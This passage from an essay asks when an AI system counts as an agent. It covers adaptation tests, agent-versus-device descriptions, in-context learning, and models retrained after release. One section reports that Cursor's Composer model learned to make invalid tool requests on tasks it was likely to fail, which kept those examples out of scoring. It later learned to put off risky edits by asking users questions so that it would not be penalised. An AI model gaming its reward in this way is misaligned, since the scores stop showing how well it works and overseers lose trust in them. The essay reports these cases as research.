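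In the main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right therefore gives a 70% chance of cheese (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and choosing left gives 30%. If the ice changes so that the mouse goes the way it chose only a quarter of the time, these figures swap. A mouse that has had enough trials to discover this will choose left, which is why it counts as an agent.

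The method can also identify what the mouse is adapting for. If the chance of getting cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese.

A finished thermostat fails the test because it would go on sending the same signals if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, a trained policy generally fails because it is fixed, while the training process passes because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

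Including the creation process makes the test much easier to pass. The knee-jerk reflex combined with natural selection would probably pass, since evolution might have produced another reflex if stretching the muscle had required a different response. The wider test therefore can't distinguish learned responses from innate ones. It also reveals little about the finished system, because in the thermostat's case the designers do all the adapting.

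Räz holds that a system owns its responses if it learned them, and a frozen policy may have learned everything it does. Kenton and colleagues' definition is narrower because it depends on whether the policy would still adapt.

### A habit that no longer adapts

Dickinson's experiment comes close to the same test. Rats with long training kept pressing a lever even though pressing it delayed their free sugar. The overtrained habit fails the test when considered alone, as a frozen policy does, but passes when considered together with the training that produced it.

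The rat is still an agent by this definition, because much of its other behaviour adapts. Even the habit would probably adapt in a new box. A driver who reaches for a missing clutch is an agent for the same reasons. Even if nothing could ever break this habit, including practice or a passenger's reminder, and the habit alone therefore failed the test, the driver would still be an agent because they could take another road or decide to go by train.

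A human habit belongs to a person who can usually notice when it causes a problem and do something else, whereas a frozen network that does only one thing has no other behaviour that could adapt.

### Device or agent?

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from Dennett's intentional stance and compare two ways of predicting a system. A device description gives the system's output for each input. An agent description gives a goal and assumes that the system mostly takes the best action for reaching it. The observer begins by considering the two kinds of description equally likely, and then applies Bayes' rule:

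*P*(agent, given the behaviour) = *M*<sub>agent</sub> / (*M*<sub>agent</sub> + *M*<sub>device</sub>)

*M*<sub>agent</sub> is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over the possible goals, and *M*<sub>device</sub> is its probability averaged over the possible input-output rules.

Orseau and colleagues apply this to a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle reacts only to its last move and the contents of the cell in front of it, while described as an agent, it heads for one of the balloons. Suppose it goes five steps right along a corridor, turns at a junction although the way ahead is clear, and reaches the red balloon after five steps up. If each step was the single best move towards that balloon, their basic formulas give an *M*<sub>agent</sub> of at least 1/44 and an *M*<sub>device</sub> of 1/40,320, which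 makes the agent description more than 99% likely. Much of the difference comes from the turn, because the cell in front of the triangle looked the same at the junction as it had all along the corridor.

A thermostat is a borderline case, since its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program, is a clearer case. It plays at a high level even without the search that AlphaGo normally uses to look ahead. Describing the network as a device takes a huge list of weights, while stating the goal of winning at go takes a few words. Orseau and colleagues therefore think there can be strong reason to describe even an entirely reactive system as an agent.

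This result depends on how the observer measures simplicity. A device description could include a general program for pursuing goals, which would make it only a limited amount longer than the agent description. Orseau and colleagues discuss reducing this problem by also counting the time a description takes to compute.

The two definitions classify the policy network differently. If the rules of go changed so that the player with less territory won, a network that received only the board position would keep playing for more territory. It would fail Kenton and colleagues' test, but the goal of winning at ordinary go would still predict its moves well. Orseau and colleagues' method finds the better description of what a system does, while Kenton and colleagues' test concerns what it would do if its actions had other effects.

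Kenton and colleagues object that the comparison works badly for a system with very few possible behaviours, and that it could lead us to mistake accidental success for agency. The first objection is sound, because we can infer almost nothing about a goal from a single move left or right. The second has little force against AlphaGo's network, which succeeds because training selected its weights for winning.

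### Learning within a conversation

A language model can take account of changed rules if its context, the text it receives as input, contains some sign of them. The context usually includes the conversation so far and the results of any tools the model has used, such as a calendar search. Each new output depends on the whole context, even though the weights stay fixed.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that adding context is mathematically equivalent to changing some of the weights. Most language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar blocks. In simplified form, each block gathers information from the text into a list of numbers and multiplies the list by a table of weights, *W*. Call the list *a* without the extra context and *a*′ with it. The block would produce the same result from *a* if its weights changed by:

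Δ*W* = *W*(*a*′ − *a*)*a*<sup>T</sup> / |*a*|<sup>2</sup>

Multiplying Δ*W* by *a* gives *W*(*a*′ − *a*), which is exactly the difference the context made. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to more recent designs, including Gemma, Llama and Mistral.

This equivalence does not by itself show that a model learns. We could also describe turning a thermostat's dial as either a new input or a change to its rule. And the equivalent change in a language model's weights lasts only as long as the context. To find out whether a model adapts, researchers have to change which actions succeed and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

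In one such test, from psychology, participants match cards by colour, shape or number and must work out the current rule from feedback. After enough correct matches, the rule changes without warning. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that language models generally adjusted to feedback faster than people did. In a different task with hidden reversals, *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) found that a single error could be enough for both people and models to switch all their responses. By comparison, the learner in the invasion game needed dozens of trials, although its weights changed after every reward.

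Models can also get stuck in routines. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave four models three interchangeable groups of tools for scheduling meetings. Only one group worked at a time, and the working group could change without notice during a 90-turn session. DeepSeek's V4 Pro tended to settle on one group early and stay with it whether or not it still worked. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 hedged by calling other groups alongside the working one. When a group that had never worked before became the reliable one, GPT-5.5 still completed 87% of the turns that followed, while Google's smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite completed 39%.

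Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had last succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. The improved hard-wired machine in the invasion game follows much the same rule. A score from 0 to 1 measured how consistently each model called only the working group. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 scored 0.86 instead of 0.14, and DeepSeek's model 0.74 instead of 0.38, but the other two hardly improved. For the stronger models, the routine resembles the habits of Bouton's rats, which a change of setting could interrupt. These models could adapt but did not always do so without a prompt.

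It is less clear that models learn from the rewards themselves. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) found that a model's answers improved as its earlier attempts and their scores built up in the context. They saw this as reinforcement learning without any change in the weights. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure with false scores that made the best attempts look like the worst, and the answers improved almost as much.

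Seeing the earlier attempts mattered more than their scores. In programming tasks, 16.3% of a model's answers matched one of ten stored attempts when it was not shown them, and 30.5% did when it was shown them with their true scores. Marking every attempt as a failure lowered the figure only to about 27%. This looks more like Miller and colleagues' account of habit, in which repetition strengthens a response regardless of its value, than like learning from reward. However, Kwon and colleagues tested only small and mid-sized models, and a score alone gives less guidance than an error message.

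Developers can make better use of rewards by adding a procedure that rewrites the model's context. *TextualRL* (2026) describes one that compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, proposes changes to the model's written instructions, and adopts them only if they raise scores on separate tasks. It improved GPT-5.5's accuracy by an average of 24.4 percentage points across six benchmarks without changing the model's weights. Together, the model and the rewriting procedure form a learning agent in the textbook sense, with the test scores as the critic.

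Such learning remains limited in long projects. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested 17 combinations of models and software on 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on one another. The weights were fixed, but the systems could keep notes and reusable skills. The best, Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and passed all five levels in 23.3% of the tasks. Some failures may reflect the difficulty of the work more than a lack of learning from it.

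Training can also make a frozen model more responsive to its context. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), researchers trained small language models on millions of puzzle games in which a familiar action sometimes stops being the right one. Further training with rewards made the models switch more decisively, but only if they already tried the right action some of the time. The defender in the invasion game had the same limitation.

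### What becomes of the frozen-policy verdict?

Kenton and colleagues said only that a trained policy "in general" won't be an agent, and many language models are exceptions. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) builds on the definition and treats agency as a matter of degree. In its comparison, a thermostat does not adapt, a language model adapts through its context, and some robotic grippers adapt by updating their parameters.

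With fixed weights, a language model always assigns the same probabilities to the same full context, so in one sense its policy never changes. The same was true of the learner in the invasion game, whose formula covered every possible history of rewards. A fixed rule of this kind doesn't rule out adaptation, because if it did, no computer program could adapt.

The verdict depends more on how long the record lasts. To make their test precise, Kenton and colleagues imagine many repeated episodes, in which the system can use earlier episodes to adjust to a lasting change. If each tool call is an episode, GPT-5.5 with Ye's instruction largely passes. If each conversation is an episode, the same model fails unless it has a memory that lasts between conversations, because otherwise it begins each one in the same state. The choice of episode is part of the observer's frame, but once the observer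 has chosen, an experiment can show whether the system passes.

### Weights that keep changing in use

Some companies keep updating a model's weights after release. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, retrains the model behind its code suggestions using data on which suggestions users accept or reject, and releases new versions throughout the day. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a similar process for Composer, Cursor's coding model, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. They turn users' responses into rewards, adjust all the weights, check that the new version is no worse, and release it. A cycle takes about five hours.

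Composer's mistakes are good evidence that this larger system adapts to the effects of its outputs. The developers at first discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a file reader. The model could therefore avoid a bad score by making an invalid request, and it learned to do so on tasks where it was likely to fail. The developers then counted these examples as failures. Later the model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written.

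Even here, each version has fixed weights while people use it. The learning happens in a loop that also includes the users, the reward system and the engineers. This resembles Kenton and colleagues' combination of a policy and the process that creates it, except that the process continues after release and learns from what the policy does in the world.

In late 2026 such frequent updating is still unusual, although *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes methods for every stage from initial training to use after release. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned before. Another is that safety reviews and other tests apply to a particular set of weights, so a model that updates its weights loses its certification. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) considers this a bigger problem than the computing time, and proposes a way for a model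 to update its weights without changing the released file. For robots, *Physical AI* (2026) recommends tracking versions and repeating earlier tests whenever learning changes the model's parameters. Developers therefore keep weights fixed partly by choice, because this makes a system's behaviour easier to check.

### Agency and moral status

Some philosophers think agency could give an AI system moral status, so that its interests would matter for its own sake. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that robust agency might be enough for moral status even without consciousness, and that certain kinds of planning, reasoning or action selection might be enough for robust agency. They do not require a system to keep learning, so one with fixed weights could still qualify. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), Patrick Butlin argues that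 systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents because their training is sensitive to how each output affects what happens next. On this view, a system that has stopped learning can still be an agent if it was trained this way. This also raises the problem of the copied defender, since a network given the same weights without training would behave identically but lack that history.
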